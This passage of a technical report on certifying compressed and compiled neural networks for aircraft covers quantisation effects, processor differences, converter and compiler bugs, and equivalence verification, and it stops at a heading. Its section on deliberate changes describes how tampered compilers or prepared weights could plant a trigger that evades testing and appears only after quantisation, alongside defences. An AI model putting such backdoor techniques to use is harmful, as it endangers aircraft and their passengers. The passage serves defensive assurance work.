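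Pruning half the weights lowered overall accuracy by 0.8 points, but accuracy changed significantly in 170 classes. Some classes improved relative to the average, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain, so pruning concentrated the damage in a small number of classes.

The smaller counts may mostly reflect chance. Hooker and colleagues used a significance threshold of 5 percent, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as significant even if compression had no effect. The count for 16-bit numbers, 58, is close to that. The count for 8-bit integers, 119, is more than twice the 50 expected by chance, which suggests a real but limited effect.

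The image counts have a similar problem, because each row comes from a separately trained group of networks. When Rane converted a single ResNet-50 to 16 bits, 10 of 7,854 decisions changed, a rate of about 64 in 50,000. The other 1,950 or so changes in the 16-bit row probably come from random differences between training runs, and the same could be true of most changes in the 8-bit row. Only the counts for 70 and 90 percent pruning are clearly higher.

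Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to examine a sample of affected and unaffected images. About 20 percent of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others, and 59 percent showed several objects, compared with 40 percent. Many of the changed answers were therefore for images with no single right answer. A safety assessor would worry more about hard images that have a definite answer, such as a runway in haze.

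Pruning also did more damage on degraded images. Removing 90 percent of the weights reduced accuracy on clean photographs by about 5 percent of its original value. The reduction was 40 percent on images with added shot noise, the grain that cameras produce in low light, but only 8 percent on images with changed brightness. A developer who tested a heavily pruned network only on clean images would miss most of the loss on noisy ones. The pruned networks were trained separately, so the experiment measures the effect of choosing to prune, not the effect of a conversion tool on a fixed network.

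### Language models and answers that cancel out

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantisation schemes to language models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and compared the compressed models with the originals on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One scheme, which used 8-bit weights but kept activations at 16 bits, changed almost no answers.

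Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils, even though changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer may only produce another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's margin, the gap in probability between its two most probable answers. Compression mostly changes answers with a small margin, and models tend to have smaller margins on questions they get wrong. When the researchers reduced the largest Llama 2 model to 4 bits, 5.0 percent of its right answers on a broad multiple-choice test changed, compared with 13.2 percent of its wrong answers.

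Suppose the original model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, compression would make 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong ones. Each question has four options, so a wrong answer can change to any of three others, one of which is correct. If a third of the 53 became correct, the model would gain about 18 right answers. Accuracy would fall by 1.2 points, although 83 answers had changed. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third become correct, which makes the fall smaller still.

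*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of decisions changed by compression roughly equals the total variation distance between the original and compressed models' probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the original model gives two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the compressed model gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the distance is 0.04. An average distance of 0.04 would predict that about 4 percent of decisions change. This could give engineers an early warning from a small test set but, like other averages, it would miss a large change confined to a few inputs.

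Experiments on language models also suggest how small changes may accumulate. Dutta and colleagues found that 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation flipped 12 to 30 percent of answers on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematical problems, but only 2 to 4 percent on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They link the lower rate to easier questions. Answer length may also contribute, because a language model takes its own earlier words as input, so a small change early on can alter everything that follows.

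A network that controls an aircraft is in a similar loop, since its output moves the aircraft and so changes its next input. Suppose quantisation adds an error of 0.001 at each time step, always in the same direction. If 90 percent of the existing deviation carries over to the next step, the deviation settles at 0.001/(1 − 0.9), or 0.01. If all of it carries over, the deviation keeps growing. Engineers have to run the original and quantised networks in a simulation of the whole loop, because a test on separate recorded inputs cannot measure this effect.

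### Recent tests on vision networks

Rane's 2026 comparison isolates the effect of deployment better than the experiment by Hooker and colleagues, because every converted version came from the same frozen weights. The table gives the share of decisions that changed when each tool converted a network to 8 bits. The brackets show the change in accuracy in percentage points. Two of the tools could not produce a working 8-bit version of DeiT tiny, a small transformer for images.

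| Network | ONNX Runtime | TensorRT | ExecuTorch | LiteRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 26.48% (−13.81) | 73.07% (−55.35) | 10.19% (−2.57) | 10.68% (−2.76) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 72.93% (−59.69) | 98.13% (−84.25) | 16.97% (−9.33) | 17.44% (−9.60) |
| ResNet-50 | 4.07% (−0.15) | 8.11% (−1.86) | 2.48% (−0.48) | 2.42% (−0.42) |
| DeiT tiny | 9.73% (−0.80) | – | – | 3.65% (−0.06) |

MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, compact designs that engineers often choose for small computers, both lost accuracy with every tool. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal most of these failures. DeiT is more worrying because ONNX Runtime changed almost one in ten of its decisions while its accuracy fell by less than one point. The results also depended heavily on the tool. With the same EfficientNet weights, ExecuTorch changed 17 percent of decisions and TensorRT changed 98 percent.

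Rane used each tool's documented default settings and expects that fewer decisions would change with careful tuning. Using more bits reduced the number of changed decisions. TensorRT's 16-bit floating-point versions changed at most 0.33 percent of decisions, and none for a language network that classifies the sentiment of sentences.

For DeiT converted with LiteRT, 84 percent of the changed decisions were on the tenth of images with the smallest margins. In a typical case for ResNet-50, the original model classified a photograph as a golden retriever, with a probability of 0.14 against 0.12 for a cocker spaniel. The 8-bit version classified it as a cocker spaniel, with 0.16 against 0.12 for the retriever.

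Rane then tried to find which type of operation was responsible by returning one type at a time to floating point. For ResNet-50 converted with ONNX Runtime, returning the additions that join two branches of the network had the largest effect, restoring 61 percent of the changed decisions. But choosing new calibration images restored 41 percent without changing any operation. Quantisation error therefore seems to build up across the network, and an engineer probably could not remove it by fixing one type of layer.

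A network can also become worse at ranking its inputs with little change in accuracy. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) compares 32-bit and 8-bit versions of four vision networks on 704 test images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0 to 66.5 percent. Wide ResNet-50, a wider version, lost only 1 to 2 percent in accuracy but 8 percent in AUC. In a two-class task, AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. If an engineer later moved the alarm threshold, the quantised network could perform much worse than its accuracy had suggested.

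Explanations of a network's decisions may also change after quantisation. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) uses two methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, to identify the image regions that influence a decision. For EfficientNet-B0, the regions identified before and after 8-bit quantisation had a correlation of about 0.67 with Grad-CAM but only 0.23 with LIME. LIME relies on random samples, so some of the change between its two results may come from the method itself. Running it twice on the unquantised network would show how much. EASA counts explanations as support for confidence in a model, and these results suggest that an applicant should produce them again for the implemented version.

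### Ordinary 32-bit networks on different processors

Even without compression, different processors can produce slightly different scores. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, using the same version of TensorFlow. The same network and input produced up to 26 different sets of final scores.

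The 64 configurations without a GPU produced between 3 and 16 different results, depending on the network, but each configuration always repeated its own result. The main cause was the order of additions, which differed because some processors can work on eight 32-bit numbers at once and others on sixteen. The number of cores also affected the results. When Schlögl and colleagues increased the number of cores on an Intel Ice Lake processor from two to four, each core had too little work to use the widest instructions, and the output changed to match that of two older Intel designs.

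The 11 GPU configurations were less predictable, and 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs. The software looks for the fastest convolution routine before the first calculation, and other activity on the computer can change which routine is fastest. In 33 runs of the same network on one Nvidia P100, the software chose six different sequences of routines and produced four different outputs. A TensorFlow setting selects the first available routine instead of the fastest. This makes outputs repeatable on one GPU, but different GPUs may still support different routines.

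These differences rarely changed a label on natural images. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, Intel processors labelled an image a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor did so with a confidence of 0.98742346. To get different labels, the researchers had to search for an input almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. The Intel processors labelled that input "shirt" and the AMD processor labelled it "coat", each with a confidence within 0.0000002 of one half. An attacker might also be able to find such inputs, since Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, show that chosen inputs can amplify small differences between mathematical libraries.

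Schlögl and colleagues kept the TensorFlow version fixed and did not turn on its optimising compiler, so their results don't cover compiler optimisations such as merging several operations into one. Louloudakis (2025) discusses these optimisations in *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations*. An aircraft developer can avoid some of the variation by fixing the processor, core count, routines and software versions, but must repeat the comparison when any of them changes.

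### 8-bit networks on different processors

Integer networks may give different results on different processors, even though adding integers gives the same total in any order. An 8-bit layer multiplies integers and adds the products exactly, but it then has to multiply the total by a scale and round it to 8 bits for the next layer, and processors may differ in how they do this. For example, if the total is 1,000 and the scale is 0.0125, the result is 12.5, which one routine may round to 13 and another to 12. These two results are a whole step apart in a range that ends at 127, whereas a single rounding in 32-bit floating point changes a number by at most about one part in 16 million.

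Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same ResNet-50 file, with the same scales, on several processors. With 32-bit numbers, every pair of processors gave the same label on all 1,000 test images. By the 3/n rule, that limits the disagreement rate for each pair to about 0.3 percent. With 8-bit numbers, two processors that used the same integer routine also agreed on all 1,000 images, but pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. Accuracy stayed about the same because the label changes cancelled out.

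*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) compares two ARM processors that use different instructions for integer multiplication. On 500 images for each of two networks, every output was identical to the last bit. The researchers also checked every intermediate result on 50 of the images and found no differences. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Shin's. The exact integer sums do not depend on the instructions used, and both processors ran the same software library, which may round the totals in the same way on each.

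In the ARM experiment, quantising the networks from 32 to 8 bits changed their decisions on 40 and 34 of the 500 images, and the changes were the same on both processors. Agreement between two 8-bit implementations is therefore weak evidence that either matches the trained model.

A developer should also check that quantisation brings a benefit on the chosen hardware. In Shin's tests, the 8-bit ResNet-50 ran about twice as fast as the 32-bit version on two processors with special instructions for multiplying and adding small integers. On two processors without them, it ran 1.65 to 1.76 times slower. Quantisation would still save memory on those processors, but it also changed the network's decisions.

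Some AI accelerators don't accept quantisation scales chosen elsewhere. Qualcomm's Hexagon accelerator ignored the scales in Shin's file without reporting an error, and accuracy fell from 75 percent to 0.5 percent. Even a short accuracy test on the target hardware would reveal this failure. A DEEPX accelerator rejected the file. When Shin used DEEPX's own quantisation, the accelerator's labels matched those of an ordinary processor on 939 of 1,000 images.

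Shin tested one device of each type, so the results may not hold for other devices of the same type. They still raise a problem for safety designs that detect faults by running the same function on two dissimilar processors and comparing the answers. If the processors used different integer routines, this ResNet-50 would trigger a false alarm on about one image in 25. Using the same routine on both would prevent these alarms, but an error in that routine would then affect both processors in the same way. Shin cites work on language models in which restricting the scales to powers of two restored exact agreement between different routines. A designer could also compare the scores instead of the labels and allow a difference of a few quantisation steps, but the comparison would then miss any fault that changes the scores by less than that.

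## Faults and tampering in converters and compilers

Rounding and quantisation can change a network's answers even when every tool works as intended. Converters and compilers also contain programming errors. Developers of open-source tools keep public lists of reported errors, and several research groups have used these lists to study which steps fail and whether users get a warning.

### What the tools do

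A converter translates a network from one framework into another format. It has to replace each operation with an equivalent, but sometimes no single operation matches. For example, one PyTorch operation can find both the largest value in each row and its position. ONNX needs two operators for this, ReduceMax for the value and ArgMax for the position, and the converter has to connect each one to the right part of the network.

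A graph optimiser rewrites the network to make it run faster. It may calculate constants in advance, remove operations that do not affect the output, or fuse neighbouring operations. A deep-learning compiler usually runs a graph optimiser, then generates code for a particular processor, arranging the data in memory and ordering the loops. In *NNSmith*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022) count 61 graph optimisations and up to 58 lower-level ones in TVM, a widely used open-source compiler.

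If one of these tools crashes, engineers notice because they have nothing to install. After a silent error, the tool finishes normally and the network runs, but its outputs are wrong. Liu and colleagues found an example in TVM, which simplified

⌊(x mod y)/i⌋ × i mod z to (x mod y) mod z

as though dividing by i and multiplying by i always cancelled. The brackets round down, so the two steps cancel only when x mod y is a multiple of i. If x mod y is 7, i is 2 and z is 10, the original expression gives 6 and the simplified one gives 7. If x mod y is 8, both give 8, and a test with that value would not reveal the error.

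### Failures in converters

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved problem reports, half from PyTorch's ONNX converter and half from TensorFlow's. The converter crashed in 112 cases and produced a network that gave wrong results in 65. About three-quarters of the failures arose while the converter was replacing operations with their ONNX equivalents.

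The causes of crashes differed from those of wrong networks:

| Cause | Crashes | Wrong networks |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software | 47 | 7 |
| Wrong type of operator or number | 22 | 30 |
| Faulty logic, for example in an optimisation | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong array size | 9 | 11 |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 11 | 1 |
| Other | 16 | 3 |

Incompatible software usually stops the conversion, so engineers notice it. With errors in types, logic and array sizes, the conversion more often finishes but produces an incorrect network.

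The researchers also converted existing networks from Hugging Face, a large public collection, and compared the outputs before and after. About 2,600 of the converted networks ran, and in 20 of them (0.8 percent) some output changed by more than 0.0000001. They then generated random networks with unusual combinations of operators. Of the 1,244 that converted and ran, 320 (26 percent) exceeded the same threshold. For the TensorFlow converter alone, 220 of 263 did. The paper's overall rate is lower, at 9 percent, because it is a share of all the random networks, including those that failed to convert or load and so could not have produced a silent error.

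Some of these differences may come from ordinary rounding. The helicopter weight estimator that Valot and colleagues ran in 32-bit arithmetic differed from the original by up to 0.0000007, so it would have failed this test, although nothing suggests a fault. The test could also miss faults, because the researchers ran the existing networks only on the sample inputs their owners had supplied. Even so, the large gap between the two groups suggests that converters are more reliable on common designs than on unusual ones.

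Operator type did not explain the failures, since networks with changed outputs used almost the same operators as the others. However, 312 of the 320 networks with changed outputs contained a sequence of operators that never appeared in a correctly converted network. Jajal and colleagues did not test these sequences in isolation, so some may have appeared only in the failing group by chance. Few of the sequences in the failing networks occurred in the converters' own test suites, which may be why the developers had not caught the errors.

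### Failures in compilers

An early survey, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Compiler Bugs* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), covers 603 errors that developers had fixed in the compilers TVM, Glow and nGraph. Nearly 20 percent involved types, especially the types of tensors (the arrays of numbers that pass through a network). The survey is now mainly of historical interest because developers no longer maintain Glow and nGraph.

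Liu and colleagues built NNSmith, a fuzzer that looks for new errors in compilers. It generates random networks from operators whose array sizes and number types fit together, compiles each network and compares its outputs with those of PyTorch. It also has to choose weights and inputs that keep the calculation within range, because an infinity or an undefined result makes the comparison unreliable. With PyTorch's usual starting weights, 57 percent of random networks with 20 operators produced at least one such result.

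In seven months, NNSmith found 72 new errors in TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch's exporter. Of these, 55 caused crashes and 17 changed outputs without warning. In one of the 17, PyTorch exported an operation with a number type that the chosen version of ONNX did not allow. Most compilers rejected the file, but TensorRT could accept it and misread the operation's settings.

A fuzzer can also report an error where there is none. Suppose one version of a network calculates 0.99999999 and the other rounds this to 1. If the next operation rounds down to a whole number, the results are 0 and 1, although both versions followed the rules of their arithmetic. Liu and colleagues reduced such false alarms by allowing a wide tolerance, which could also hide small errors.

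Shen (2026), in *Data-driven Test Generation for Fuzzing AI Compiler*, reports 266 previously unknown errors in four compilers. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes 42 confirmed errors, of which 26 came from faulty logic and 6 changed outputs or the compiler's internal description of the network.

Two recent studies examine torch.compile, the compiler built into PyTorch, which compiles a network while the program runs. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 123 errors in the part of the compiler that turns a Python program into a graph. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only silent errors and traces the causes of 116.

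Of these 116, 44 arose when the compiler translated operators into simpler operations or code, 39 involved memory, and 23 involved building or reusing the graph. The other 10 had various causes, including wrong compiler settings. In one graph error, the optimiser removed an absolute-value operation it had wrongly classified as unnecessary. In one memory error, the generated code read from the wrong address because the compiler had generated it for a different data layout.

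An aircraft developer is unlikely to install torch.compile on the aircraft, but might use it to speed up verification of the trained model. A silent error could then make the reference outputs wrong. If engineers traced the resulting discrepancy between the reference outputs and those of the implemented model, they might find that the implemented model was correct.

### Errors that a comparison can miss

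Some silent errors appear only after several runs. Li and colleagues describe a small model that keeps a counter and returns the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler reused old code that no longer matched the counter. A back-to-back test that restarted the model before every input would have checked only the first answer, which was correct.

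*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) looks for this kind of error and began with 135 candidate reports from four frameworks. Code generated in advance for an aircraft would not have this compiler's store of old graphs, but it could still fail to clear a memory area between runs. Engineers therefore need to test long, uninterrupted sequences of inputs as well as single inputs.

At least 17 of the 44 operator errors appeared only with unusual inputs, such as extreme values or very large arrays. Array sizes are usually fixed in an aircraft network, but an extreme value inside the network could still occur in flight. The resulting error could resemble an added spike, with correct outputs on almost every test and wrong ones in a small region. At least 7 of the 44 errors depended on an operator's settings, which are also fixed in a finished network. These errors are more likely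 to affect most inputs, so even a short back-to-back test would probably reveal them.

Fuzzing the compiler would not reliably find these errors first. Li and colleagues ran five test generators, including NNSmith, on versions of PyTorch that contained 77 known silent errors. They counted an error as found only if a test failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Together, the generators found 26 of the 77 errors and none of the 15 that involved the graph. A developer who fuzzes a compiler and finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence that it contains no silent errors.

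Unlike the makers of a compiler, who need it to work for every network, a developer needs it to work for only one network, at fixed array sizes, on one processor, and can concentrate all the tests on that case.

### Why these records give no failure rate

The share of silent errors varies widely with the way researchers select their cases:

| Study | Cases | Number | Silent share |
|---|---|---|---|
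| Jajal and colleagues | Resolved reports on two ONNX converters | 200 | 33% |
| Shen, Ma and colleagues, as counted by Li and colleagues | Fixed errors in three compilers | 575 | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | Errors found by fuzzing | 72 | 24% |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | Confirmed errors found by fuzzing | 42 | 14% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Fixed errors in one part of torch.compile | 123 | 23% |
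| Li and colleagues | All reports of torch.compile errors | 1,582 | 16% |
| Li and colleagues | High-priority reports on torch.compile | 138 | 41% |

The last two rows come from the same project, but the high-priority reports cover only the second of the two years. PyTorch's developers evidently consider silent errors more serious than most other bugs, so a study of high-priority reports will contain more of them.

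Every study based on user reports probably underestimates the share of silent errors, because users report what they notice. Suppose a compiler contains 50 errors that cause crashes and 50 silent ones. If users report 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, the public list will contain 40 crash errors and 10 silent ones, so the silent share will appear to be 20 percent instead of 50. Yuan and colleagues also note that crashes are easier to detect and report.

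Many bug reports describe users' mistakes rather than errors in the tool. Huang, Shen and colleagues, in *False-Positive Bug Reports in Deep Learning Compilers*, studied 1,075 closed reports and discussions about TVM and Intel's OpenVINO, and classified 448 as mistakes by users. The most common causes were a wrongly configured environment, incorrect use of the tool and a misunderstanding of its features. Researchers who study faults in tools exclude such cases, but a developer can't, because a correct tool with the wrong settings can also produce a wrong network.

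None of these records shows how many networks people converted or compiled without trouble, so they cannot give a failure rate per installed model. A popular tool may have a long list of errors because many people use it. The closest figure to a rate is the 0.8 percent of existing networks whose outputs changed in the experiment by Jajal and colleagues, but those networks came from a public website and the researchers used an unusually strict threshold. An aircraft developer can use the records to decide what to test, but not to calculate the probability that a particular implementation is wrong.

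### Deliberate changes

Accidental errors arise regardless of which tests engineers have planned, but someone who tampers with a converter or compiler can choose an unintended function that those tests are unlikely to trigger. For example, an altered compiler might produce a network that misreads an image only when the image contains a particular pattern. If the pattern occurs by chance in one image in a billion, a test on a million random images has about a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

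Such a test would still give a valid bound on the disagreement rate for ordinary images. But the attacker can place the pattern in front of the camera, so the pattern's frequency in normal operation does not limit the risk.

Tampering with the trained model can be harder to trace, because every tool may be working correctly. In Rane's tests, quantisation accidentally changed some of a network's answers. Someone who controlled the weights and knew which conversion would follow could try to make a harmful change appear only after that conversion. The model could then pass its checks before quantisation or compilation and behave differently once installed, so even a perfect record of the trained model's behaviour would not rule out such tampering.

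The evidence must therefore include checks on the converted model that go beyond comparisons on ordinary data. EASA treats quantisation as part of learning, which helps because the applicant then verifies the quantised network too. However, EASA's suggested adversarial tests cover only the trained model, so they could miss an unexpected change during later optimisation or compilation. If an attacker has instead corrupted the training data, the model learns the fault, and comparing the trained and converted versions cannot reveal it.

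The Aerospace Industries Association (2024), a US trade body, warned in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* that the committees writing machine-learning standards were dealing with unintentional errors but not intentional ones. It asked the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 to include protection against attacks in the first issue. It argued that existing security standards might help protect the software on the aircraft, but would not fully protect the training data or the computers used to build the model. The first issue of ED-324 was still a draft in October 2026.

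### Defences

Aviation's established defence against faulty tools is tool qualification, in which a developer shows that a tool is reliable enough for a particular use. DO-178C requires it when a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion standard, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), sets out the method. The Aerospace Industries Association explains that qualification gives assurance that the tool does the job as well as a person would. The requirements are strictest for a tool that can put an error into the aircraft's software, such as a code generator.

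Qualifying a general deep-learning compiler to that standard would be difficult. It contains many optimisations, its developers change it often, and the qualification applies only to the version the applicant examined. A small code generator that supports only a few kinds of layer is a more realistic candidate.

Engineers can instead leave the compiler unqualified and verify the code it produces. If they rely on a back-to-back test, the program that compares the outputs may need qualification, but it is far simpler than a compiler. However, the test covers only the inputs that engineers run, whereas a sound argument about the compiler would cover every input.

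Engineers can build the network with two unrelated compilers and investigate any difference larger than rounding would explain. A second compiler may also reject a faulty file outright, as most others did with the faulty PyTorch export that TensorRT could accept. But if both compilers read the same ONNX file, and it is valid but contains a fault, they may both reproduce the fault. Engineers therefore also have to compare the results with those of the original network running in its training framework. NNSmith, which generates its networks through PyTorch's exporter, found 10 errors in that exporter as a by-product.

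Engineers can also review the generated code. For a small network in plain C, they can check each loop against the model description and use a program to confirm that every weight is identical. Review is good for finding operations that should not be there, such as a test for a particular input pattern. It is less reliable for details such as the memory error described above, where the generated line looked normal and differed from the correct one only in an offset. There is also little to review with some tools, such as TensorRT, whose optimiser is not public.

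Restricting the operators a network may use removes some errors altogether. Of the 116 silent errors in torch.compile, 48 involved turning a Python program into a graph, reusing old graphs, or operations that overwrite their own input. A developer who starts from a fixed graph without such operations should avoid most of these. Replacing functions based on the exponential with simple clamps, as Valot and colleagues chose to do, may also help, because 13 of the errors involved numerically sensitive functions at extreme values. A list of permitted operators is not enough if faults depend on how the operators are combined. Permitting only particular sequences of layers, and testing those sequences with many weights and settings, would be safer.

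Tool qualification and restricted operators mainly address accidental faults. Two teams can detect tampering with a build computer by building the network separately from the same files and checking that the results match bit for bit. If both teams downloaded the same altered compiler, their results will still match, and they would need a different compiler to expose the alteration.

All of these comparisons may miss weights that someone has prepared to change the network's behaviour after quantisation, because two correct tools may produce the same harmful network. To guard against this, engineers can run adversarial tests on the final version and control who can change the weights. They can also add a separate monitor to limit the damage from a function they fail to find, as long as the same person could not have tampered with the monitor too.

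## Proofs that two versions of a model agree

A back-to-back test covers only the inputs that engineers run. In equivalence verification, a program tries to prove that two networks agree within a tolerance on every input in a stated region. If it succeeds, translation cannot have added a spike taller than the tolerance anywhere in that region, however narrow the spike. Like back-to-back testing, equivalence verification cannot reveal a spike that both networks contain.

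### What a proof can establish

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define two kinds of agreement. Networks f and g are ε-equivalent on a region X if

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in X

They are top-1 equivalent if both give their highest score to the same class for every x in X.

Two versions can produce scores within a tight tolerance and still choose different classes, because a tiny change can reverse a near-tie. They can also choose the same class with very different scores, since doubling every score leaves the class unchanged.

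The region is usually a box, with a range for each input. For a network with a few sensor inputs, the box could cover the whole operational design domain. For an image network, researchers usually take one photograph and let each pixel vary slightly, so the proof applies only to images very close to that photograph.

A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input on which the networks disagree) or no answer. When it cannot decide a region, it usually divides the region and tries again. This can make it good at finding narrow faults. Suppose translation has added the spike from the first section, which is 0.0002 wide. A verifier that treats both outputs as formulas in x can quickly prove agreement on any interval that excludes the spike. It then halves only the remaining intervals, and can find a point inside the spike after about 12 halvings. Random testing would need about 15,000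 inputs for a 95 percent chance of finding it. When the networks have many input variables, however, there are far more ways to divide the region, and the verifier may run out of time.

### Why it helps to analyse both networks together

Suppose a network multiplies its input, which lies between 0 and 1, by 0.33. Quantising the weight to the nearest sixteenth gives 0.3125. A tool that analyses the networks separately finds that the original output lies between 0 and 0.33 and the quantised output between 0 and 0.3125. These ranges alone don't rule out an original output of 0.33 and a quantised output of 0 for the same input, so the tool can only bound the difference by 0.33.

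That case would require x to be 1 in one network and 0 in the other. A joint analysis uses the fact that both receive the same x:

0.33x − 0.3125x = 0.0175x

The difference is therefore at most 0.0175, which is nearly 19 times smaller.

The separate analysis can reach a similar result by dividing the range of x, but it needs 125 equal pieces to lower the bound to 0.02. If a network with five inputs needed 125 pieces per input, the tool would have to check about 30 billion boxes.

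In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried to prove with two existing verifiers that a network agrees with an identical copy of itself, which should have been easy. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours, and DeepPoly's approximations were too coarse to prove it. ReluDiff, which analyses both networks together, proved it in less than a second.

To extend the joint analysis through several layers, ReluDiff tracks the difference between each pair of corresponding units. Suppose a unit outputs y in the original network and y′ in the quantised one, and the next layer multiplies these by w and w′. Then

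w′y′ − wy = w′(y′ − y) + (w′ − w)y

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the new weight change.

### Where a ReLU layer loses precision

If the inputs to both versions of a ReLU unit are positive throughout the region, the difference between them passes through unchanged, and if both are always negative, the difference becomes 0. The difficult case is a unit that can be on for some inputs and off for others.

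Suppose the units in the example subtract 0.1 before applying ReLU, so their outputs are ReLU(0.33x − 0.1) and ReLU(0.3125x − 0.1). The original unit switches on at x = 0.303 and the quantised one at x = 0.32. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the outputs still differ by at most 0.0175. But the difference is no longer a single linear function of x. A simple tool records only that the quantised output minus the original lies between −0.0175 and 0.

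The next layer shows what the tool has lost. Suppose it has a weight of 0.6, which becomes 0.625 after quantisation. The smaller first weight lowers the final output and the larger second weight raises it, so the two changes partly cancel. The tool no longer knows which differences occur with which values of x, so it has to treat them as independent:

0.625 × [−0.0175, 0] + 0.025 × [0, 0.23] = [−0.0109, 0.0058]

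The true difference is at most 0.0052, so the bound is about twice as large as necessary. In a deep network, this excess can grow from layer to layer.

Dividing the region reduces the excess. If the tool splits the range at x = 0.32, both units are on throughout the upper part, where the formula in x is exact. In the lower part, the quantised unit is always off and the original output is at most 0.0056. The combined bound is then 0.0052, the true maximum. ReluDiff splits the input that it estimates most affects the difference between the networks.

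VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, preserves more of the relationship between units. It describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so x might be written as 0.5 + 0.5e. If two units both depend on e, their differences can still cancel in a later layer. This description is called a zonotope, and VeryDiff keeps one for each network and another for the difference between them. A ReLU unit can be always on, always off or undecided in each version, which gives nine combinations, and VeryDiff adds a new error term to the difference in only three of them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two identical networks. Separate zonotopes show only that the difference lies within [−1, 1], while VeryDiff's joint method proves that it is exactly 0.

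### What the tools have proved

Paulsen and colleagues shortened the weights of 49 networks from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove 842 statements that the two versions agree. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and ReluVal, the next best tool, proved 413. The statements covered collision-avoidance networks, handwritten-digit classifiers and a network that recognises human activities from phone sensors. The table gives ReluDiff's results for some of the digit networks and the activity network, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement.

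| Network | Hidden units | Permitted changes to each example | Proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 300 | Every pixel by up to 3 grey levels | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds |
| Digits | 1,024 | Every pixel by up to 3 grey levels | 100 of 100 | 78 seconds |
| Digits | 4,096 | Every pixel by up to 3 grey levels | 22 of 100 | 39 hours |
| Digits | 4,096 | Any values for three pixels | 100 of 100 | 5 minutes |
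| Activities | 500 | Every input by up to 0.1 | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds |

The method can reach its limit abruptly, as the largest digit network shows. If the 78 unproved cases all ran for the full 30 minutes, the 22 successful ones took less than a minute each on average. The same network was easy to verify when only three pixels could change, so the difficulty depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network.

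The tolerances were loose. For the digit networks, whose scores typically ranged from −10 to 10, the tolerance was 1. ReluDiff checked only the target class's score, so these proofs do not show that the chosen class stayed the same.

Paulsen and colleagues then developed *NeuroDiff* (2020), which approximates the difference between ReLU units more closely. In a later comparison on pruned digit networks, Teuber and colleagues proved 457 cases with VeryDiff and 410 with NeuroDiff. On the cases both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 4.5 times faster.

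In a separate test on pruned digit-recognition networks, VeryDiff proved 352 cases. The leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 175, and another, Marabou, proved 10. However, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62. Engineers who want to find faults as well as prove their absence would benefit from running both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN.

### Proving that the class stays the same

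Joint analysis helps much less with top-1 equivalence. Suppose a tool proves that compression changes the gap between any two class scores by at most 2. If the original network scores one class only 0.1 above another, the compressed network might reverse their order. Top-1 equivalence must hold at every such near-tie, so a bound on the difference is rarely enough to prove it. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference even slowed these proofs down.

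They therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the same class only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. If the network converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, a confidence of δ means that the highest score exceeds every other score by at least

ln(δ/(1 − δ))

With δ at 0.9, this gap is about 2.2. If each score changes by at most 1, any gap changes by at most 2, so the compressed network must choose the same class wherever the original was at least 90 percent confident. This would rule out an added spike that changes a confident answer, a fault that random tests and searches near class boundaries are likely to miss.

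The property does not cover inputs on which the original is less confident, and it can hold even where the original's confident answer is wrong. On networks that classify particle collisions for CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 cases of this property and α,β-CROWN proved 18. For some networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the original's confidence was at least 99.99999 percent, a guarantee too narrow to be of much use.

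### Hardness and practical size

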